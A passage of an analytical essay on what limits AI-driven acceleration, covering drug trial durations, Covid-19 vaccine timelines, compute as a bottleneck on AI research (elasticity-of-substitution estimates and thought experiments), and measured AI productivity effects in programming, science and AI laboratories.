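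Several mediocre tests in a row are no substitute for one good test. In another version of the model, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test at 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates, while three tests at 0.6 find one for every 70. A second test can even make the choice of drugs worse if its results agree closely with the first test's but poorly with results in patients, as could happen with two animal experiments that share a flaw.

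Scannell and Bosley think the best tests tend to fall out of use because they work so well. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted patients' responses well, so companies found good drugs. After the patents expired, further research in those areas became unprofitable, and companies were left with the diseases whose tests predict badly. This explanation fits the history, but it is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the correlation between test results and patients' responses for most tests. The model also leaves out the cost of raising a correlation by 0.1, which may be much harder than buying faster screening machines.

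The best use of AI in drug discovery might therefore be predicting how patients will respond rather than designing more molecules. Scannell expects only a modest effect in the near term because the data on poorly treated diseases are too unreliable to train accurate models. He adds that companies have little incentive to develop better tests because rivals can use what the tests reveal about a disease for free. More capable AI may get more out of poor data, but it can't learn facts about patients that nobody has recorded.

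### The dispute over one-year trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people and the laws of physics. He still expects important biological discoveries to come at least ten times as fast.

A tenfold rise in discoveries would not bring cures that soon unless trials also became much faster. If discovery takes two years and trials and review take eight, the first AI-designed drugs reach patients in year ten. Companies could develop ten times as many drugs at once, but they would need far more trial sites and volunteers. They would also have to wait years for patient results to help them design the next generation. Amodei partly agrees. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he worried that the approval pipeline "will get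 jammed up" and argued that regulators should loosen a system designed for drugs that barely work.

In the same interview he suggested that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year, but he didn't say whether he meant one phase or all of them. The table starts from the 14-year example. Its third row uses an estimate from FDA officials, which Lrytas reports, that AI and continuous monitoring of data could shorten trials by up to 40%. The officials said that an average of 45% of the time between Phase I and the application for approval may be "dead time" spent on paperwork and administration.

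| Change | Discovery (years) | Trials | Review | Total | Speedup of one drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |
| Faster discovery | 2 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Faster discovery, trials 40% shorter | 2 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Faster discovery, one year per phase | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Faster discovery, all trials in one year | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Asimov Press, 2026), the biologist Ruxandra Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. If AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, but each trial would still have to recruit as many patients and follow them for as long. The extra successes would still be valuable. In Paul and colleagues' figures, doubling the Phase II success rate alone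 would give 1.5 times as many drugs per dollar, about the same gain as making discovery free.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. A rat model predicts patients' responses so well that 84% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two new drugs are in late-stage trials, because showing that a drug prevents fractures costs $500 million to $1 billion. Companies typically have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years.

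Amodei has a stronger case if AI designs drugs with larger effects. In a trial that counts events such as fractures, with half the patients on the new drug, the number of events needed is roughly

$$\text{events} = \frac{31.4}{(\ln h)^2}$$

where h is the risk with the new drug divided by the risk in the comparison group. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level.) Suppose 4,000 women take part, and 2% of those on a placebo break a bone each year. A drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs about 247 of them, which takes 3.6 years. A drug that prevents 60% needs only 37, which takes eight months.

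An effective existing drug can cancel this advantage. If the comparison group takes a drug that prevents half of all fractures, a new drug that prevents 60% lowers the remaining risk by only a fifth. The trial then needs about 630 fractures, which would take more than 17 years to occur among the same 4,000 women. A trial can also be too short to show whether a drug is safe. Under international guidelines, the safety data for a drug meant for long-term use should include at least 100 patients who have taken it for a year. Fitting every phase into one year would mean relaxing that guideline, however well the drug works.

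Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures. AI could help find such early markers, but regulators have to be convinced that the markers predict real benefits. That took 12 years for bone density, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an unclear approval process. She also recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only needs to be notified. Industry leaders told her informally that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

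Teslo is right that better predictions alone won't shorten trials, and Amodei is right that much better drugs could. A one-year trial is plausible for a drug with a large, quick effect on a disease that has no good treatment, but much less plausible for a disease that progresses slowly or when the new drug has to outperform an existing one.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Early results suggest that AI helps with the first steps of drug development. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished Phase I by the end of 2023. Of these, 21 (88%) had succeeded, compared with about half of all drugs. If later success rates stayed the same, this higher Phase I rate would raise the overall chance of approval from 7.9% to about 13%. In Phase II, where a drug has to show that it works, only four of ten succeeded.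 That is close to the usual rate, but with only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the clearest examples. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and says it went from choosing the target to Phase I in under 30 months. The first volunteers took the drug in late 2021. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20. Only 18 patients took that dose, so a larger trial could easily give a different result. Discovery was unusually fast, but the first two phases took about as long as they do for many other drugs.

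BenevolentAI's eczema cream missed its main goals in a Phase II trial in 2023, and Recursion dropped a drug for a blood vessel disease of the brain in 2025 after early signs of benefit faded. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib got further, and the company announced in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Its designers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends partly on the definition.

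People sometimes give AI too much credit. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* discusses a cancer vaccine that technology enthusiasts presented as an AI discovery, though it had entered Phase I in September 2022 after years of laboratory work. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from the start. Even if many of the drugs now in trials succeed, it will take years to tell whether AI has raised the rate of approvals.

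### Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much faster trials can go when governments make them a priority. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and American government researchers had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, Phase III began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised its emergency use on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence was published. Designing the vaccine took only about two of those days because researchers had already spent years working on related viruses and on mRNA technology, which gets the body's own cells to make a piece of the virus.

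It took nine months to go from the first volunteer to emergency authorisation, about 14 times faster than the 10.5-year average for a new drug. But emergency use requires less evidence than full approval, which came in January 2022. Measured to full approval, the process was 5.6 times faster than average.

Much of the saving came from doing steps in parallel. Moderna began Phase II before it had finished following the Phase I volunteers, and manufacturers made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Normally a company would risk losing a fortune on a vaccine that failed, but the American government took on much of that risk. By August 2020 it had agreed to pay Moderna about $2.5 billion and was backing several other vaccines. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine 18 days after the company applied.

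The trial was also fast because Covid-19 was so common. Within a few months, 196 of about 30,000 participants fell ill, 185 of them in the placebo group. Money couldn't shorten the safety follow-up, because the FDA wanted at least two months of data on half of the participants after their last dose. Fast development also didn't guarantee an effective vaccine. CureVac used similar technology, but its first vaccine was only about 47% effective in Phase III, and the company abandoned it.

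Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested an old drug, was even faster. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and by June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among seriously ill Covid-19 patients. Hospitals across the country took part, doctors had few forms to fill in, and researchers only had to find out who was still alive after 28 days. Running an Alzheimer's trial this way would make recruiting patients much easier, but researchers would still have to wait to see how quickly the patients' memories got worse.

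## Computing power as the limit on experiments in AI research

AI research has few of the delays that hold up a drug trial. Nobody has to recruit patients or wait for cells to grow, and nearly all the work happens on computers, from writing the code for a new training method to analysing the results. AI companies also know their own models well, so they can choose the tasks that suit those models best. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on the subject held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025. One participant, who worked at a leading AI company, had used AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

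Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works just by thinking about it. They have to train models with and without it and compare the results, which takes computing power. Denain and Wu report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that AI companies use most of their research computing power before the final training run begins, on experiments, artificial training data and models that they never release.

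A company can copy an AI researcher in seconds, but it can't get more chips that quickly, because new chip factories take years to build. The AI researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

### The cap when the number of chips is fixed

Benjamin Jones's way of averaging tasks also works for two inputs, labour and experiment compute. Let w be the weight of compute in the average, which is roughly its present share of research spending. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, the labour term in the average shrinks to zero as labour becomes unlimited, and only the compute term remains. With compute fixed, progress can speed up by a factor of at most

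$$w^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

With equal weights (w = 0.5) and σ = 0.7, the exponent is −2.33 and the cap is about 5. Jones's fixed-budget model gives higher caps because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on more of the scarce input, whereas this formula assumes that it can't buy more chips. With w = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, for example, the cap is 4 in Jones's model and 2 in this one.

The table shows how much faster progress becomes with more labour and the same number of chips. The last column gives the cap if compute has a weight of two thirds, while the other columns use equal weights.

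| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 | 38 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no cap | no cap |

The cap rises very steeply as σ approaches 1, and there is no cap once σ reaches 1. But the value of σ makes little difference for a tenfold increase in labour, so experience with modest increases is little help in predicting the effects of very large ones.

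The value of 0.7 comes from a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval on how easily workers and equipment can replace each other in American factories. Researchers at Epoch AI applied it to AI research because nobody had measured σ in that field.

### Two answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure how easily compute can replace labour in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have bought enough extra compute to raise its share of their spending.

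The companies did buy far more compute per employee, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, compute does not cap how much extra labour can speed up progress. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousand times as much labour would make progress about 330 times as fast.

AI companies want to know what works in their largest models, and as these models grow, a realistic test needs more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it used to train its models. They then estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

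The same purchases can support both conclusions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the price of computing halves, wages stay the same, and a company buys four times as much compute per researcher. Its spending on compute per researcher doubles even though compute is cheaper, so compute seems to replace labour easily (σ = 2). But suppose a near-frontier experiment now needs eight times as much compute as before. Each experiment then costs four times as much, and the company runs half as many per researcher. Because it spends twice as much per researcher on experiments despite their higher price, experiments seem hard to replace with labour (σ = 0.5).

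The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is also doubtful because final training runs have been found to take only a minority of research computing, although companies may define training differently. One critic calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. This error would not affect σ if the figures were too low by the same factor every year, but nobody knows whether they were.

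The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. An alternative calculation gives 0.89, which they describe as similar. But 0.89 is below 1, which implies a cap, though with equal weights the cap is above 300. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero or below in every check. Whitfill and Wu also note that if compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer so much. That favours the near-frontier version somewhat, but 27 observations from four companies are not enough to settle the matter.

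### Getting more out of the same chips

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute limits AI research less than factory data suggest. Economists' estimates of σ for the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speedup at a factor of between 2 and 100. Many of these estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it a thousandfold or more. Estimates also tend to be higher over periods long enough for firms to reorganise, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

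Factory data also show the effect of hiring more workers, but not of making existing workers cleverer or faster. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

Davidson also argues that laboratories need experiments, and that better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many such models. This speeds up research only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If companies have to test ideas near the size of their largest models, and spend every efficiency gain on making those models better, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

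Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, because in that case the growing number of researchers couldn't have made up for the missing experiments, but it is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7.

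One of the main disagreements among the five AI researchers Forethought interviewed was how far researchers can rely on small experiments. One estimated that having AI run experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5%, another said 15% to 20%, and a third said tenfold. Small experiments are already standard practice, and coding time often limits them more than compute does, so faster coding would allow many more. But some methods do not work in small models. One researcher suspected that training a model on human feedback, which worked for GPT-3, might not have improved GPT-2, so someone who tested it only on the smaller model could have given up on a very good idea.

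The interviewees disagreed about other savings too. Some thought AI could choose experiments much better than people do. Others said that competent researchers already choose almost as well as possible, or that companies already use their chips very efficiently. Laboratories can also improve a model's instructions, the software around it or its specialised versions with little compute, and one interviewee said that a shortage of skilled people limits specialised versions more than a shortage of chips does. Davidson roughly ranks his own arguments and puts this one first: there are several such routes to much better AI, and a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked them all.

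Davidson also can't believe that an unlimited number of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts that the cap on the speedup is below 30. With equal weights, a cap of about 30 requires a σ of 0.83, so he thinks the true value is probably between 0.83 and 1. Because he works out this range from his guess about the speedup, it isn't separate evidence for that guess. The range also depends on his assumption of equal weights, since a σ of 0.83 gives a cap of 7.6 if compute has a weight of two thirds.

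The interviewees' guesses imply a lower value. They imagined 900 times as much thinking and estimated, on average, that overall AI progress would be about 5 times as fast. With equal weights, that gives a σ of 0.72, almost the same as in American factories. Their full range of 2 to 20 times gives values from 0.5 to 0.93. These figures ignore crowding, and σ would be higher if part of the extra labour went to waste. Five people's guesses are not a measurement either, but they suggest that people who do this work don't find a cap well below 30 absurd.

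Davidson is unsure, but estimates a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could achieve within a year what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training compute.

### Improvements that need large models

Companies could replace large experiments with small ones if the same improvements helped models of every size. Some improvements do, and Epoch AI gives the example of layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a sensible range. It helped the small networks of 2016 and still helps today's models. Others help mainly large models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did little for the small models researchers first tried it on in 2019, but became important once models grew large enough to run short of memory. The experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found both kinds of improvement.

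In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues asked how much of past progress came from each kind. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. The improvements also overlapped, so their combined gain was 7.9 times rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

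Most of the missing progress seems to come from improvements that help large models more than small ones. The most important is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. To perform as well as the Transformer, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute in the smaller of two comparisons and 29 times as much in the larger one. By extrapolating this trend to the models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain since the LSTM. The change of design accounted for a factor of 352 and a better balance between model size and training data for a factor of 3.7, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else.

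If this is right, algorithms seemed to improve steadily partly because companies kept training larger models. With a fixed number of chips, that part of the progress would slow even if AI researchers kept having good ideas. This would also weaken Davidson's argument based on the past ten years, since growing training runs may have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods.

However, the extrapolation is very long, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), thousands of times fewer than leading models. Even a small experiment would have shown that the Transformer was much better than the LSTM, though not how much better it would become. Large models may therefore be more important for getting the full benefit of an idea than for discovering it.

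Past discoveries also suggest that the compute used for experiments need not grow as fast as the compute used for the largest models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop improvements in training. Among 36 improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the compute needed to develop the compute-intensive ones doubled every year. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Over a similar period, the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the compute needed for an important discovery fell relative to that needed for a large model.

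### Slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents a thought experiment in which AI companies have less labour instead of more. It compares three companies that use the same total compute, equivalent to running one H100, a common AI chip, for 10 million years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
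| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | all like today's median | today's mix | all like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a real company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. A calendar year feels like 50 years to them, and their chips seem to run at a fiftieth of their actual speed.

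According to the post, NormalCorp would probably need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. Losing that much labour would therefore make research at least ten times slower. If gaining labour has a similar effect in the other direction, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the post's best guess is 20 times. To allow for crowding, the post gives AutomatedCorp 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp but reduces SlowCorp's workforce only to a fifth of NormalCorp's.

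If compute is a bottleneck, cutting labour would probably slow research by a larger factor than a proportional increase would speed it up. With equal weights and σ = 0.7, a hundredth of the labour would make research 27 times slower, but a hundred times the labour would make it only 3.7 times faster. The post itself gives the example of a farm with enough water for its land, which would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. The two effects are equal only when σ is 1, so someone who believes the speed-up has a low cap can agree that SlowCorp would be crippled and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

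The post replies that today's balance between labour and compute is not special. The amount of compute AI researchers work with has varied more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and companies would like to hire people who think 50 times as fast but cannot. A commenter answers that the field had years to adapt to each increase, whereas SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips for every researcher. Nobody there would know how to use them, and an ordinary large training run would not finish within the week. The commenter adds that a company that had developed under those conditions would have automated far more of its work and would do much better. If so, SlowCorp's failure is stronger evidence of the harm done by sudden change than of the value of labour, and the tenfold estimate for AutomatedCorp is too high.

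Other commenters suspected that extra thinking between experiments soon stops helping, or that 200,000 researchers would mostly find the same ideas. The post gives good reason to question any claim that faster researchers would make almost no difference, but its figure of 20 is no better supported than Davidson's 30.

### Smaller returns to research

Fixed compute also reduces how much progress each increase in labour eventually brings. The returns to research, r, are the number of times a technology's level doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and equal the parallelization exponent λ divided by the difficulty exponent β. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from growth rates since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. OpenAI's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language models had become about three times more efficient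 to train each year.

Ho and Whitfill combined labour and compute into one measure of research effort, giving compute a weight of about two thirds based on OpenAI's research budget. Effort then grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r was about 0.96. But this is the return when labour and compute grow together. If only labour doubles, effort rises by a factor of 2 to the power 1/3, or 26%, and r falls to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from the number of published papers were somewhat above 1, the usual threshold for progress that keeps speeding itself up, but they also fall below 1 when divided by three to reflect growth in labour alone.

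The factor of three depends on σ being exactly 1. As labour became more plentiful, the penalty would grow if σ were below 1 and shrink if it were above 1. The penalty would also shrink if better algorithms reduced the computing power each experiment needs, as Davidson expects, because researchers could then run more experiments on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and models too weak for a firm conclusion, partly because the estimates leave out the ideas companies take from academic research.

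### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill therefore suggest experiments that give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and finding out how much progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ.

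A small trial would probably be inconclusive. With equal weights, a team given four times as many researchers and the same chips should progress twice as fast if σ is 1, and 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.7. Differences between people would easily hide this gap. With 100 times the labour, the team should progress 10 times as fast if σ is 1 and 3.7 times as fast if σ is 0.7, which would be much easier to tell apart. Few laboratories could hire that many people for a trial, but they could run that many AI agents.

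Most published experiments with teams of agents have not tested this. *AIRA_2*, for example, gave every additional agent its own chip, so labour and compute increased together. The scaling tests by Gundlach and colleagues come closest to Ho and Whitfill's second proposal, but they used very small models. Experiments at the size of leading models would cost as much as training one, so only a few companies could run them.

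METR (2026) points out that most benchmarks for AI research either have no human results for comparison or have them only for 8 or 40 hours of work. The benchmark problems can also be much easier than improving an algorithm that experts have already optimised heavily.

Companies could help by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the shares of research spending that go to people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and for how fast their algorithms improve. Their September 2026 paper still treats experiment compute as a possible bottleneck of unknown strength. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published a month later, models only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves the division of compute between researchers and experiments to future work.

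Better data may not end the disagreement. At the Georgetown workshop, some participants expected AI research to accelerate until AI far surpassed people, while others expected it to level off because of a shortage of compute, tasks that AI can't do or a lack of real-world data. Toner and colleagues found that both groups could explain away most evidence against them. If progress continued, those who expected a plateau could say that the bottleneck had not yet taken effect, and if it slowed, those who expected acceleration could say that AI would soon remove the obstacle. It would be harder to explain away the results of one measure they propose, which compares how much compute companies give to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people.

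## What happened when AI took over part of the work

By late 2026, companies and outside researchers had measured how AI affected the pace of software development, science and AI research. They usually reported the largest gains for single tasks, smaller gains for whole projects and the smallest for final results such as released software. Single tasks are also the easiest to measure, so most of the best-known figures come from them.

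### Programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source software they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

METR began a larger trial later that year, when the tools were better. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% sooner with AI and new recruits about 4% sooner, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. By then, many programmers kept tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the trial. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial likely understated the benefit, and METR decided to redesign it.

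Later studies measured output rather than working time. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests, or proposed changes to a program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law can turn such figures into a rough estimate of how much coding mattered in the first place. Suppose that one part of a project goes s times as fast, and the whole project goes S times as fast as a result. The part's original share p of the binding work (the work that determined how soon the project finished) was then

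$$p = \frac{1 - 1/S}{1 - 1/s}$$

| Speedup of the whole project | Share if the part went 2 times as fast | 4 times | 12 times | If the part took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 46% | 31% | 25% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 36% | 33% |
| 1.7 | 82% | 55% | 45% | 41% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 55% | 50% |

If coding came to take almost no time and the whole project still went less than twice as fast, coding had been less than half of the work that limited the project's speed. A 180% rise in coding activity with a 30% rise in releases implies that coding was 36% of that work, so releases would be only about 1.6 times as frequent even if coding took no time.

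That calculation assumes both measures are accurate, but both have problems. Programmers with AI may produce more code that nobody needs. GitHub, the website where most programmers store their work, received about a billion saved changes in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026, but the amount of useful software is surely not growing 14-fold. If useful coding became only twice as fast, it made up 46% of the binding work rather than 36%.

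The number of releases can also understate the gain. A company that releases a new version every month may keep to that schedule but put three times as many improvements into each version, and a count of releases would show no change. The gain in releases could also grow over time, even if coding gets no faster, as firms hire more testers or rewrite their approval rules.

### Scientists

The gap between output and progress may be wider in science. In an essay for Persuasion, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth describes an analysis, published in Nature, of 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by nearly 5%, and they engaged 22% less with each other's work.

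These figures do not show that AI tripled anyone's output, because scientists with large teams and plenty of data may adopt AI sooner and would publish more anyway. If AI did triple the output of half the scientists in a field, the field would publish twice as many papers on a range of topics 5% narrower, or about 2.1 times as many per topic. More papers would repeat each other, as happens when too many researchers choose from the same list of directions.

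Requarth attributes the narrowing to AI tools' need for large datasets, which draws their users towards questions that already have plenty of data. He concludes that science is getting more papers but fewer breakthroughs. The evidence he cites supports the first claim better than the second, because it measures papers, citations and topics rather than breakthroughs.

He also describes a study in Science of more than two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Scientists who wrote with language models posted 36% to 60% more preprints. Papers with more complex writing used to be more likely to get published, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. Suppose a group posts 50% more papers, but the share that journals accept falls from 40% to 30%. The group then publishes only 12.5% more papers, while reviewers have 50% more to read.

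### Tasks inside AI laboratories

AI companies have gone furthest in handing their own work to AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions on GitHub in the United States, according to a study in Science. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

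The largest gains came on a narrow test that the company repeats with each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely on code that experts have already improved.

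Anthropic also compared the models' judgement with its researchers'. It gave the models 129 situations in which a researcher's choice had led a project off course, and had them suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other situations, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models therefore seem more useful for catching poor decisions than for replacing a good researcher's judgement.

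Some of the work AI does would otherwise never have been done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. The company would probably not have had someone spend four years on it, so the fixes made its system more reliable but did not put the company four years ahead.

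Anthropic built an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The index grades work from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI works entirely on its own. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude reached level 4 in 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates closely with a person.

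If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If the other 64% at level 3 or above also went 1.33 times as fast, the overall speedup would be about 1.7 times. These figures are only illustrations, because the index measures how involved AI is in the work, not how much time it saves. Anthropic worked out the grades from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the field has no standard method for this, and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries risks.

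OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports heavy use with a less certain effect on progress. By mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' time for every day a person worked. They also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they had much more computing power as well. Agents did so much of the troubleshooting that one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

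Its agents also needed a lot of help. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts more weight on the tasks that agents complete reliably. He estimates from figures OpenAI updated in November that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. Google's figures suggest about nine minutes.

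Naam puts the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could do at 16 minutes. This includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, so OpenAI's own figure is lower. Forecasts that convert benchmark scores into task lengths give roughly nine hours, about 33 times Naam's figure. He argues that benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while real research is messier. He also finds that this length grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

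Naam's figures are a good reason not to use benchmark scores to measure how long an agent can work alone. But even an unreliable agent can save time. Suppose a researcher can do a task in six hours, or spend half an hour instructing an agent and checking its work. If the agent succeeds half the time and the researcher does the whole task after each failure, the average is 3.5 hours, a speedup of 1.7 times. If instructing and checking take three hours, the average is six hours and the agent saves no time. The length of task that agents can do 80% of the time is therefore a poor guide to the speedup unless we also know how long checking takes.

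Anthropic says that human review of code is now a bottleneck, and that its employees have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue.

### Whole research projects

Anthropic also let a team of agents run a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project scored results on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

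The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers. The agents' method did not work as well on full-sized models, where the company would want to use it.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work closer to ordinary research. They gave the agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with no score to maximise. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the two papers rejected both results.

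Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the difference between the projects is what one would expect if agents do best when they can measure their own progress. If the original authors have to start again, the agents' fast coding doesn't produce results any sooner.

### How much faster AI companies progress

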